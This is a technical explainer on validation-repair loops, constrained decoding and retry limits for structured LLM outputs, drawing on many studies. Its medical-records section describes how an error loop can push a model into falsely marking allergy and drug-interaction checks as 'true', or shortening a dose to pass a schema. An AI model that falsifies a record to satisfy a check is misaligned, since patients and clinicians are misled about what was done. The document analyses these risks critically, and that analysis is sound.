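Sometimes it is better to change the rule than to retry. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke length limits 18 times, often by small margins, such as 251 to 315 characters in a field limited to 250. All 18 outputs passed when Verma rechecked them against higher limits. If the limit is arbitrary, raising it avoids a retry that forces the model to cut something, possibly a qualification the reader needs.

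The identifier `888_7th_avenue` is faithful but invalid because it starts with a digit. An error message can include the rule that identifiers must start with a letter, but that rule doesn't determine which of several valid identifiers to use. If the model uses `building_888_7th_avenue` for one document and `avenue_888_7th` for another, both pass, and the database treats one building as two.

Across all nine models, 679 of the 704 outputs that failed on the first attempt passed later, so such loops are good at producing valid outputs. Because every retry included an error message, the results don't show how much the messages contributed. Verma also did not check whether the content was correct before or after the retries.

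### Repairs to medical records

Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, ran three open models on 320 invented clinical cases and checked their outputs against a schema for electronic health records. With up to three repairs, the number of outputs that fitted the schema rose from 854 (89.0%) to 950 (99.0%) out of 960. The first repair fixed 77 outputs, the second fixed 19, and the third fixed none.

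Shen did not measure clinical accuracy or compare diagnoses and doses before and after repair, although the repair prompt asked the model to preserve accuracy. The study reports that no output went from valid to invalid, but this follows from the design, since the loop only sends invalid outputs for repair.

Many of the repairs were probably harmless. A model wrote "BD" for twice a day, as British doctors do, where the schema required the American "BID". Another wrote `CPT_74140` where billing systems use the bare code 74140. Shen classifies 102 of the 106 original failures as representation problems like these.

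But that classification covers any value outside a permitted list, and two of the lists can force a false statement. Every output has two safety flags, for allergy checks and drug-interaction checks, and the validator accepts only "true" for either. If an output indicates, perhaps correctly, that no allergy check took place, the model gets an error message asking for a different value. Changing the flag to "true" lets the output pass but does not perform the check. The study does not report how often this happened.

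The list of dose units has a similar gap. It contains mg, ml, g, mcg and units, so the validator rejects mg/kg/hour, a normal unit for a drug given by continuous drip. Shen mentions this unit among the failures that three repairs did not fix. That failure was better than a repair that shortened 0.5 mg/kg/hour to 0.5 mg, which would have passed even though the original dose for a 70 kg patient is 35 mg every hour. The validator also accepts diagnosis codes that have the right format but do not exist.

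### How quickly repairs stop helping

Kiecker and colleagues measured the effect of each repair round on programming tasks, where a compiler or a set of tests supplies the feedback. They ran six setups with three models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini) and allowed up to ten repairs. The table gives the average relative increase in completed tasks over the previous round, so going from 10% to 20% of tasks counts as a 100% increase.

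| Setup | 1st repair | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat loop, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
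| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in the first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Most of the gain in every setup came from the first three or four repairs. Within a setup, the curves for different models had similar shapes even when the models started far apart, so the loop's design seems to affect the pattern more than the model does. The study ran each configuration only once, used fairly cheap models, and did not compare the results with blind resampling.

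The last two rows come from the same tool. In one version, the original prompt included the tests the code had to pass. In the other, the tests were revealed only through error messages, and the first repair raised the number of completed tasks almost tenfold. Most of that improvement came from information about the task's requirements that the original prompt could have included. The quizzes in the DSPy experiment followed the same pattern. When the prompt did not mention JSON, 2.8% of quizzes were valid without retries and 93.4% with them. When it mentioned JSON, 37.6% were valid without retries.

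A large gain from the first retry can therefore be a sign that the prompt leaves out a rule.

### Writing the message

Before sending an error message, the program should fix what code can fix and collect all the faults it can find. *When Can Text Replace Vision?* (2026), a study in which models transcribe diagrams into structured data, does this in stages. If a transcription is invalid, the program first raises the output limit, in case the transcription was cut short, and later applies a few fixed clean-ups that cannot change the content. It sends an error message only if the output still fails. The message includes the rejected transcription and an instruction to preserve the visible shapes, labels and directions.

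An error message should identify the fault and show how to fix it. Handschuh and colleagues had a model write rules in their own rule language and tested two messages for the same punctuation error. The model fixed its draft at the first request in 5 of 10 runs when the message was "expected ';'", and in all 10 when the message specified the fix. In a larger set of drafts, messages that specified the fix raised the number of repairs within two attempts from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15. Stating the rule may not be enough. In Verma's study, GPT-4o mini used up its retries on one identifier although every message included the required pattern, `^[a-z][a-z0-9_]{2,30}$`. A sentence such as "start with a lower-case letter and use no spaces" might have worked better.

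When a check compares the output with a stored value, the error message should leave that value out. Suppose the loop in the company report example asks for both years' revenue and checks the 2023 figure against the $388 million on record. If the message gives 388 as the correct 2023 figure, the model can copy it and leave a wrong 2024 figure unchanged. The output then passes, but the match is no longer evidence that the model read the figures correctly. It is better to report that the 2023 figure does not match the records and ask the model to read both figures again. Handschuh and colleagues likewise hide their test cases from the model.

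The model also needs a valid way to report that it has no acceptable answer. Otherwise it may respond to the error message by inventing one, as with the pen priced at −5 or the missing allergy check. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) proposes storing an explicit "unknown" when validation fails, asking the user for clarification, or repeating only the step that failed. Its design identifies which fields a text contains separately from extracting their values, so a program can retry one value without regenerating the rest.

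This also protects fields that have already passed. A prompt can forbid changes to them, but code can enforce the ban by taking only the failed field from the new output and keeping the others from the old one. For the 74-word passage in the company report example, the message might read:

```text
The passage has 74 words. The limit is 30.
Copy a shorter passage from the report, word for word.
It must still give the revenue and the year.
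Do not change the revenue or the year.
If no passage of 30 words or fewer gives both, return "unknown" for the passage.
```

Keeping the other fields fixed prevents the kind of damage seen in the tweets, where fixing one thing spoiled another, but it also preserves any errors in those fields.

The ban does not work when a rule concerns several fields at once. If an invoice's items do not add up to its total, the program cannot determine which figure is wrong, so it cannot safely keep any of them. The loop can instead prompt the model to reread the whole invoice without showing it the rejected figures, which is blind resampling.

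## Enforcing the format during generation instead

Constrained decoding prevents format errors such as the missing brace in the company report example, so a loop never has to retry because of them. This saves calls to the model, but it can produce different answers than a retry loop would, and researchers disagree about whether those answers are worse.

### How masking works at each token

The mask is the list of tokens that the grammar allows at a given point. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, renormalizes the remaining probabilities by dividing them by their sum so that they add up to 1, and then draws the next token.

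Suppose that after `"revenue": ` the model gives 412 a probability of 60% and 388 a probability of 10%. The other 30% goes to a quotation mark, because the model sometimes writes "$412 million" as text. The schema requires a number, so the mask removes the quotation mark. Renormalizing the remaining 70% raises 412 to 86% and 388 to 14%.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the total probability of the allowed tokens, 0.7 in this case, the feasible mass. The mask has little effect when the feasible mass is close to 1, but when it is small, the software pushes the model into text it would rarely have written. At many points in a JSON object, the grammar allows only one token, and the software emits that token however low a probability the model assigns it.

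A mask limits which tokens the decoder can emit but doesn't change how the model ranks them. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that a mask doesn't guarantee that the output will end or that its content will be correct. In practice, the output may not even fit the format. When Singh and colleagues had providers enforce the schema on their meeting transcripts, the outputs of two Gemini models fit it about ten percentage points more often, but those of GPT-5.4 fit it less often (80.8%, down from 86.9%). The share of correct values barely changed for all three models.

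### Why masking and resampling return different answers

Blind resampling draws from the model's own distribution, restricted to valid outputs. Every valid output keeps its original probability, divided by the share of attempts that pass:

probability under resampling = P(output) / P(any valid output)

Masking divides by something else, the feasible mass at each token of that particular output, multiplied together:

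probability under masking = P(output) / (feasible mass at token 1 × feasible mass at token 2 × …)

Resampling divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, so it preserves the odds between any two of them. Masking's divisor varies from one output to another, which distorts those odds. *AdapTrack* (2025) derives this distortion. Masking raises an output's probability by the largest factor when the model would otherwise usually have broken the format before completing it.

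Blind resampling and masking can produce very different outputs, as a case with two possible first tokens shows. The model starts with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. It produces a valid output 10% of the time after A and every time after B. On average, 100 attempts give 9 valid outputs that start with A, 10 that start with B, and 81 failures, so 10 out of 19 outputs returned by blind resampling, or 53%, start with B. Masking allows both first tokens, since either can lead to a valid output, and then forces a valid ending, so only 10% of its outputs start with B.

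Suppose a model has to name the customer on an invoice, and the schema permits only two names, Acme Holdings and Brown & Co. The model usually starts with "Acme", and then usually continues with "Industries", which is not on the list.

Perhaps Acme Industries is the seller, Brown & Co is the buyer, and the model tends to mistake the seller for the buyer. That mistake usually fails the check, so resampling removes most of these errors. A mask allows "Acme" but blocks "Industries", so the output records a sale to Acme Holdings, which has nothing to do with the invoice.

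Alternatively, Acme Holdings may be the buyer and trade as Acme Industries. In that case, the model has identified the right company but tends to write the wrong name for it. Masking corrects the name, while resampling discards most of the right answers and returns Brown & Co more than half the time.

| | Correct in a single attempt, ignoring format | Blind resampling | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
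| B (Brown & Co) is correct | 10% | 53% | 10% |
| A (Acme Holdings) is correct | 90% | 47% | 90% |

The pass ratio explains the middle column. Right answers pass ten times as often as wrong ones if B is correct, and a tenth as often as wrong ones if A is correct. Masking doesn't use this difference because it prevents failures from occurring. In this example, its accuracy exactly matches the base accuracy, since the first token determines the answer and the mask doesn't affect that token. A mask that does affect the deciding token can raise or lower accuracy.

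In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) use an even simpler case to prove that the two distributions differ. In a version with three coin flips, every sequence of 0s and 1s is valid except 111. Resampling returns each of the seven valid sequences with probability 1/7. Token-by-token checking changes the outcome only when the first two flips are 11, because it then forces a 0. It therefore returns 110 with probability 1/4 and each of the other six with probability 1/8.

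They also show why someone would accept the distortion, since enforcing the format during generation can take far less sampling. If only one sequence of 20 flips is valid, resampling whole sequences takes an average of about 21 million token draws, compared with 40 when each token is checked as it is drawn. In the two-token case, resampling takes 5.3 attempts on average and masking takes one.

Some methods aim to match resampling's distribution with less computation. According to *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), exact conditioning would weight each token by the chance that the model will complete a valid output after it, which gives 0.09 for A and 0.10 for B. That chance is hard to compute in a real model. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) instead records every dead end the sampler reaches and subtracts its probability from later draws. The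 samples follow resampling's distribution exactly, with fewer wasted calls.

Matching the model's distribution doesn't make outputs accurate, though papers on these methods treat departures from it as damage. A method that resamples with less compute has the same pass ratio as ordinary resampling, so it would also return Brown & Co too often when the customer is Acme Holdings.

### Whether format constraints cost accuracy

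*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the dispute. They gave five models maths problems, word puzzles and classification tasks, and compared free text, prompts that requested a format, and the providers' JSON mode. The models reasoned worse under format restrictions, and usually worst in JSON mode. Classification was often as accurate as with free text or more so, perhaps because the restriction ruled out answers that were not among the options.

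Part of the loss had little to do with JSON as such. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names, every one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON-mode responses put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. The model had to commit to an answer before it had done any reasoning. JSON mode is also not the same as enforcing a schema, and when Tam and colleagues tested schema enforcement on GPT-4o mini, it did rather well:

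| Task | Free text | Format requested in the prompt | JSON mode | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Last letters | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

Schema enforcement scored higher than the prompt alone on all three tasks, although most of the gaps are within the variation between prompts.

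The company .txt, which develops the constrained decoding library Outlines, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt found that one of the JSON-mode prompts contained the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt wrote a prompt that showed the fields and a worked example, and used it for Llama 3 8B with and without masking. Masking scored slightly higher on last letters (77% against 73%) and in reruns of the other two tasks (78% against 77% and 44% against 41%).

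The company has an interest in the result, and four points on a 150-question test is about six questions. Kurt's criticism of the prompts is more convincing than the claim that masking improves accuracy. The scoring method affected the results even more than masking did. Kurt scored one set of recorded answers from the original study in three ways. A strict pattern gave 35%, the language model that Tam and colleagues had used as a parser gave 57%, and a more tolerant set of patterns gave 61%.

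### Asking for a format and enforcing it

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the two possible causes by keeping the prompt fixed and switching only the mask on and off. They tested ten models on competition maths, graduate science questions, logic puzzles and writing, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. If an answer did not parse, they extracted it by other means, so a broken format did not count as a wrong answer.

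For the six open-weight models, asking for the format lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by 3.9 percentage points on average, while masking lowered it by 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant loss, 36 already had it before masking. Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free text. For a program that can only use valid outputs, the gain in validity is well worth the loss in accuracy from masking.

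The loss may come from shorter reasoning. In 71% of the paired answers, the formatted version was shorter than the free one, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. This happened about equally with and without the mask.

Three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost almost no accuracy without masking, and did better on the logic puzzles. But GPT-5.4 nano did much worse when the provider enforced a format other than JSON. With enforced XML, its maths accuracy fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforced JSON didn't cause this problem on the same questions.

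Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, got the opposite split. On 200 grade-school maths questions, asking for JSON helped two of three models, and the mask did the damage:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Verma's figure for enforced JSON on gpt-oss-20b is noisy, but 25 points on Llama is too large to be chance. Qwen3-8B is in both studies. On competition maths, Lee and colleagues found that it lost 9.1 points when the prompt asked for JSON and 15.6 when the software also enforced it. On Verma's easier questions, it gained 4.2 points from the request and lost 1.2 to the mask. The effect therefore varies even for one model, and a developer has to measure it with the model, schema and task they plan to use.

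Such measurements are easy to get wrong. In Verma's first run, the free-text condition left Qwen3-8B's long reasoning mode on, and most answers hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion. This produced an apparent 27-point effect of format.

Speed is less of a concern than it once was. Verma found that masking slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, compared with older estimates of at least 2.

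### Small models

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, with between 0.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on 1,000 generated problems each. When a mask enforced a JSON object with only an answer field, the share of valid outputs rose from 61.5% to 100%, but the share with the right answer fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

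The fall is smaller for a program that can only read valid JSON. Without the mask, many of the right answers were in outputs that did not fit the schema, and only 12.0% of outputs were both right and valid. The mask lowered that share by one percentage point.

Ray did not test retrying, but the published rates allow an estimate. If retries resemble the outputs that already passed, blind resampling returns right answers as often as those outputs were right. The table leaves out two tasks on which the models scored almost zero either way.

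| Task | Right in any format | Fits the schema | Right among those that fit | Right with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | 32.2% | 33.0% | 10% | 5.3% |
| Tracking an object | 29.0% | 98.7% | 29% | 16.5% |
| True-or-false logic | 36.8% | 33.3% | 82% | 33.3% |

The same kind of schema check has a pass ratio of about 0.2 on arithmetic, 1 on object tracking and nearly 8 on logic. Retrying would help greatly with logic but seriously hurt arithmetic, where it is best to extract the number from the malformed output. These estimates are rough because they pool three models and many questions, some of which may never have produced a valid output. Still, they suggest that resampling would have worked better than this particular mask on all three tasks.

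One likely reason is that the schema left no room for reasoning. In a smaller follow-up with four models, 26.8% of answers were correct with the answer-only schema, 36.5% with an added field for a short rationale, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem before formatting the answer.

Ray's calendar experiment is harder to explain. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every output fitted the schema with or without the mask, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without it to 48.0% with it. In 102 of the 104 failures with the mask, the only mistake was the length of the meeting. For example, a 30-minute meeting with Leo was entered as 180 minutes.

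Given the same prompt, masking alone should not change the answers of a model whose outputs are already valid, because a mask that blocks only invalid tokens has almost nothing to block. This matches Verma's tests of function calls, in which two models whose calls were always valid had exactly the same accuracy with and without enforcement.

So the calendar loss probably has another cause. The software's grammar may have been narrower than the schema, for instance by fixing the order or spacing of the fields, or the software may have had a bug. Ray does not identify the cause, but reports that one model's accuracy in the main test depended on which serving software enforced the schema. Whatever the cause, a developer who checked only validity would have missed the loss, because validity was 100% both times.

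Masking does not always make small models less accurate. In Ray's main test, SmolLM2, the largest of the three models, became more accurate with the mask. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models of up to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks such as reading receipts and filling in function calls. Masking made every output valid and raised the content score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.77 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of these tasks depend more on copying than on reasoning, and many of the errors made without masking were wrong data types, such as a price written as the text "$4.98" where the schema required the number 4.98.

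The mask could not add content that a model left out. One task required a web search followed by an email. The smallest model called only the search function, and its output passed because the schema required at least one call. The Llama model made both calls and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

### What the theorem on masking proves

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that masking does no harm if the comparison is fair. They present a proof and experiments on eleven open models.

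The proof takes the model's reasoning as fixed and looks only at the final answer. It assumes that the correct answer satisfies the constraint. Let P be the probability that the model writes that answer without a mask, and let Z be the feasible mass at each of its tokens, multiplied together. Then:

probability of the correct answer with masking = P / Z

Since Z is a product of probabilities, it can't be more than 1, so masking can't lower the probability of the correct answer. If the mask removes anything along the way to that answer, the probability goes up.

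The algebra is right, but P is the probability that a single attempt gives a correct answer in the required format, so an output with the right content in the wrong format counts as a failure. A retry loop rejects such outputs and draws again. Its probability of returning the correct answer is P divided by the share of attempts that pass, which is also at least P. The theorem compares masking with doing nothing about invalid outputs, so it can't show that masking beats retrying.

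The case with tokens A and B satisfies the theorem in both versions:

| | P | Z | Masking (P/Z) | Resampling (P/0.19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is correct | 0.10 | 1 | 10% | 53% |
| A is correct | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% | 47% |

Masking does at least as well as P in both cases, but much worse than resampling when B is correct. In general, masking does better than resampling when Z is smaller than the share of attempts that pass. That happens when the model is more likely to break the format while producing the correct answer than it is overall.

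In the experiments, the prompt and the required output format were the same with and without the mask, and masking matched or beat free generation almost everywhere. Some gains were very large. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% on grade-school maths in JSON, because almost none of its unmasked outputs parsed. Nguyen and colleagues scored strictly, and their examples of parsing failures include correct JSON inside a code fence that a program could have removed. They argue that a schema should allow every format its owner considers correct. That is sensible, but it also means that much of the measured benefit depends on how strict the parser is.

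The more interesting gains come from what the paper calls validity constraints, which rule out answers that cannot be right. In the last-letters puzzle, the answer for four names must have four letters. Llama 3 8B was right 53.6% of the time when it reasoned freely and then answered in JSON. Enforcing the JSON format alone did not change its accuracy, but requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%, the largest gain the paper reports from such a constraint. In one example, a model listed the letters o, y, a and a in its reasoning but answered "oya". With the four-letter constraint, it answered "oyaa".

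A retry loop could apply the same rule by rejecting "oya" and sampling again. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this, so their result is better evidence that the rule helps than that the mask does.

The theorem also holds only if the format permits the correct answer. When the pen is priced at −5, masking blocks the minus sign and the model has to write something else. That output passes on the first attempt, so there is no failure in the log for anyone to notice.

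A mask can lower accuracy even when it allows a correct answer, if the model would not naturally use that wording. In a small test on film reviews, Nguyen and colleagues restricted the answer to "Positive" or "Negative", the words in the prompt, and accuracy stayed the same or nearly the same. When they banned those words and allowed only alternatives such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. Developers who list permitted values should therefore use the labels the model would choose on its own, and include them in the prompt.

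### Choosing between masking and retrying

The studies differ on how much masking hurts performance, but they all support letting the model reason in free text and applying the format afterwards. In Lee and colleagues' tests of open-weight models, answering freely and then reformatting the answer in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly reduced it in two. Letting the model think before its formatted answer produced larger gains, but significantly reduced accuracy in 11 of the 72 comparisons.

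A single call can do the same job. Nguyen and colleagues left the reasoning unmasked and turned the mask on only for a short JSON answer at the end. On the last-letters task, Qwen3-1.7B scored 65.2% this way and 9.8% when it had to reason inside the JSON object. The switch added fewer than 15 tokens, while a second call roughly doubles the token count. If the software supports neither, the schema can at least put the reasoning field before the answer field.

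The reformatting step may copy the answer incorrectly, as Tam and colleagues occasionally saw with Llama 3 8B. If the free-text answer is regular enough to parse, reformatting it with code is safer than using a model. Otherwise, a program can check that the model's formatted value also appears in the free text.

Tasks that involve little reasoning, such as copying an invoice number, don't need the separation. Masking from the first token is usually fine for these and avoids the second call.

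Masking is the better choice for syntax, types and field names, especially if a model rarely gets them right. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that with a simple prompt, models of 7 to 9 billion parameters produced no outputs that were both correct and valid JSON, although they solved many of the problems. Blind resampling could run for a very long time on such a model. If right answers break the format more often than wrong ones do, retrying selects against the right answers, so masking is also a better fit there, provided the mask leaves room for the model's reasoning.

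Retrying is better when a failed check is evidence of a mistake, such as confusing the seller with the buyer. It is also the only option of the two for rules that a mask can't apply to a half-written output, such as requiring an invoice's items to add up to its total.

Many systems need both a mask for the syntax and a retry loop for the content checks. Suppose 70% of outputs fit the schema, and 69% of those also pass the arithmetic check from the earlier example. The loop needs about 2.1 attempts on average without a mask and about 1.4 with one. With the mask, every retry is due to a possible error in the figures. This assumes that masking doesn't change the content, so the developer should first compare masked and unmasked answers on a sample.

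Using a mask to enforce a closed list of customers or products calls for more caution. The developer can have the mask enforce only the field's type, then look the value up afterwards. "Acme Industries" would then fail the lookup, and the program could retry or ask a person. If the mask has to enforce the list, adding a "none of these" entry and mentioning it in the prompt may still not help. A model that has already written "Acme" can no longer choose that entry, because the mask allows only "Holdings" next.

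## Deciding how many retries to allow

Any loop that checks content needs a limit on attempts, and the best limit depends on how often wrong answers pass and how much harm they do. Across a batch of questions, answers that pass later are usually less accurate because the easy questions pass first, though on any single question a late pass is as likely to be right as an early one.

### How retrying filters the questions

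Suppose half the questions a system receives are easy and half are hard. The model answers an easy question correctly in 90% of attempts and a hard one in 10%. The check accepts every correct answer and 20% of wrong ones, so its pass ratio is 5.

On the first attempt, 92% of answers to easy questions pass the checks, but only 28% of answers to hard questions do. So nine in ten of the questions that get a second attempt are hard, as are nearly all of those that get a third. A passing answer to a hard question is more likely to be wrong than right, since every 100 attempts at hard questions produce 10 right answers that pass and 18 wrong ones that pass.

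| Attempts allowed | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy of all returned answers | Accuracy of answers that pass on the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 57.2% | 16.6% | 26.2% | 78% | 52% |
| 3 | 60.1% | 21.2% | 18.7% | 74% | 38% |
| 5 | 63.3% | 27.0% | 9.7% | 70% | 36% |
| 10 | 66.1% | 32.0% | 1.9% | 67% | 36% |
| No limit | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% | 67% | |

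Per 100 questions, unlimited retries add about 17 right answers and 23 wrong ones to those from the first attempt. The check still raises accuracy from 90% to 98% on easy questions and from 10% to 36% on hard ones. A limit of one attempt gives higher overall accuracy only because it leaves most of the hard questions unanswered.

Answers that pass on later attempts can be more accurate than those that pass on the first. Suppose half of a company's invoices print a total but no line items. A check that the items add up to the total has nothing to test on these invoices, so it accepts every first answer, including the wrong ones. All later passes come from invoices that the check can test, and they are more accurate than the first batch.

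### What a wrong answer costs

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one and a missing one counts as zero, then one attempt in the example earns 0.40 points per question, two earn 0.41 and three earn 0.39. Two attempts are best, but only just. The best limit changes quickly with the cost of a wrong answer:

| Cost of a wrong answer, if a right one earns 1 | Best number of attempts |
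|---|---|
| 0.5 | No limit |
| 0.6 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 |

If a wrong answer does six times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should not answer at all, because even the first attempt produces one wrong answer for every five right ones.

If c is the cost of a wrong answer, another attempt pays when the answers it adds are accurate enough:

accuracy needed = c / (1 + c)

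If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, an attempt is worth allowing only when more than half of the answers that pass on it are right. The second attempt barely meets this threshold, at 52%. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm, the threshold rises to 80%, and only the first attempt exceeds it. This rule leaves out the price of calling the model, and including it would lower the best retry limit further.

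For a single question of known difficulty, the same condition uses the pass ratio:

π/(1 − π) × T/F > c

This condition is the same for every attempt. If calls were free and each question's difficulty were known in advance, a system would therefore either retry until an answer passed or not try at all. At a cost of 1, it would answer all the easy questions in the example, skip all the hard ones, and earn 0.48 points per question. A fixed limit earns less because the loop cannot distinguish easy questions from hard ones in advance.

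Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, reviews studies of how AI systems improve with more computing and cautions against reading too much into a decline of this kind. The decline is specific to one procedure, here returning the first answer that passes. A larger budget cannot make the best available system worse, since a team can leave the extra attempts unused or use them another way.

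### False passes in programming tests

Stroebl and colleagues first measured this trade-off in detail, on short Python exercises from the HumanEval benchmark. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model. They used HumanEval's original unit tests as the check, and a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, to find which of the passing programs were correct. For example, one task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

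The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited retries would still have been less accurate than GPT-4o with a single attempt.

To find the best limit, the researchers gave each correct program a score of 1, a missing program 0, and a wrong program that passed the checks a penalty between 0 and 8. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even when the score ignored the computing used.

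As in the example, the cause was that most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers approximated the benchmark with two groups of tasks. The model had an 87% chance of solving each task in the first group, which made up 58% of the tasks, and a 13% chance for each of the rest. A quarter of its wrong programs passed. With these values, the best limit was at most three attempts at each of the costs they plotted (0.7, 1 and 2). At a cost of 10, the same kind of calculation gave a best limit of zero for almost every model.

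These limits should not be copied. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones. The best limit was much higher for some of them, especially when wrong programs did little harm, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The gap between weak and strong models also came largely from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would have changed the results.

The programs that wrongly passed also ignored instructions about naming, line length and comments more often, and this was true of every model. A reviewer may therefore find their bugs harder to spot.

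### Wrong answers from stronger models

Iyengar, in October 2026, reanalyzed these programs along with data from other benchmarks. The analysis rests on the formula given earlier for right answers within N attempts. If a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all, that formula is:

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

For a hard question in the example, a is 0.10 and s is 0.28, so allowing two attempts gives a right answer 17% of the time. Replacing a with s − a gives the probability of a wrong answer, which is 31%. The figures in the table are averages of these probabilities over the easy and hard questions.

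Iyengar also measured the share of each model's wrong programs that passed HumanEval's original tests. This share rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and ranking the 17 models by either measure gave almost the same order. Two other programming benchmarks showed the same pattern.

Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result. It is compatible with their finding about weaker models, though it may look like the opposite, because one finding concerns the share of wrong programs that pass and the other concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. Of the programs that pass, 31% are wrong for the weak model and only 3% for the strong one, because the strong model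 writes far fewer wrong programs.

In this example, the pass ratio falls from 20 to about 3 when the strong model replaces the weak one, even though the tests are the same. A developer who changes models therefore has to measure the ratio again and reconsider the retry limit. If a second model scores the answers, the developer can compensate by raising the passing score, which removed the effect in Iyengar's data. This isn't possible with pass-or-fail tests because they have no score to adjust.

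### Why early results don't predict later ones

Average accuracy on the first attempt isn't enough to set a limit. Here are two invented workloads with the same check, which accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones:

| Attempts allowed | Every question at 50% | Half at 90%, half at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% right, 10% wrong | 50% right, 10% wrong |
| 2 | 70% right, 14% wrong | 57% right, 17% wrong |
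| No limit | 83% right, 17% wrong | 67% right, 33% wrong |

Both workloads have the same pass rate on the first attempt. Retrying works well on the first, where every question has an even chance of passing on each attempt, and poorly on the second, where the chances differ between questions.

Real workloads tend to look more like the second. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. The actual figure is 61%, according to Iyengar, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

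Dorner and colleagues prove a related result for verifiers that score each answer. In their setting, using more compute means raising the passing score, so the loop rejects more answers before accepting one. They show that the accuracy observed up to any given amount of compute is compatible with both zero and perfect accuracy at larger amounts. Under a common assumption about how the verifier trades one kind of error for the other, accuracy can't fall, but it may still level off or become perfect.

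In their experiments on grade-school maths questions, using Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B as the verifier gave the same accuracy when the loop drew few samples, but a noticeable gap opened when it drew more. The verifiers' performance on easily rejected answers had not shown which was better at judging the most convincing ones.

The proof doesn't directly cover a fixed rule, which has no passing score to raise. But a developer who extrapolates from the first one or two attempts faces a similar problem, because those attempts mostly show how the model performs on easy questions.

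### When more attempts keep paying

The case for high limits comes mainly from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, kept growing over the whole range. With some models, it grew by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in samples.

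When a program can recognize a correct answer, a problem is solved if at least one attempt is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs and feature requests from public software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one. Five attempts with this cheap model also solved more issues than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price. These models are now old, but the comparison still shows that retries can replace a more expensive model.

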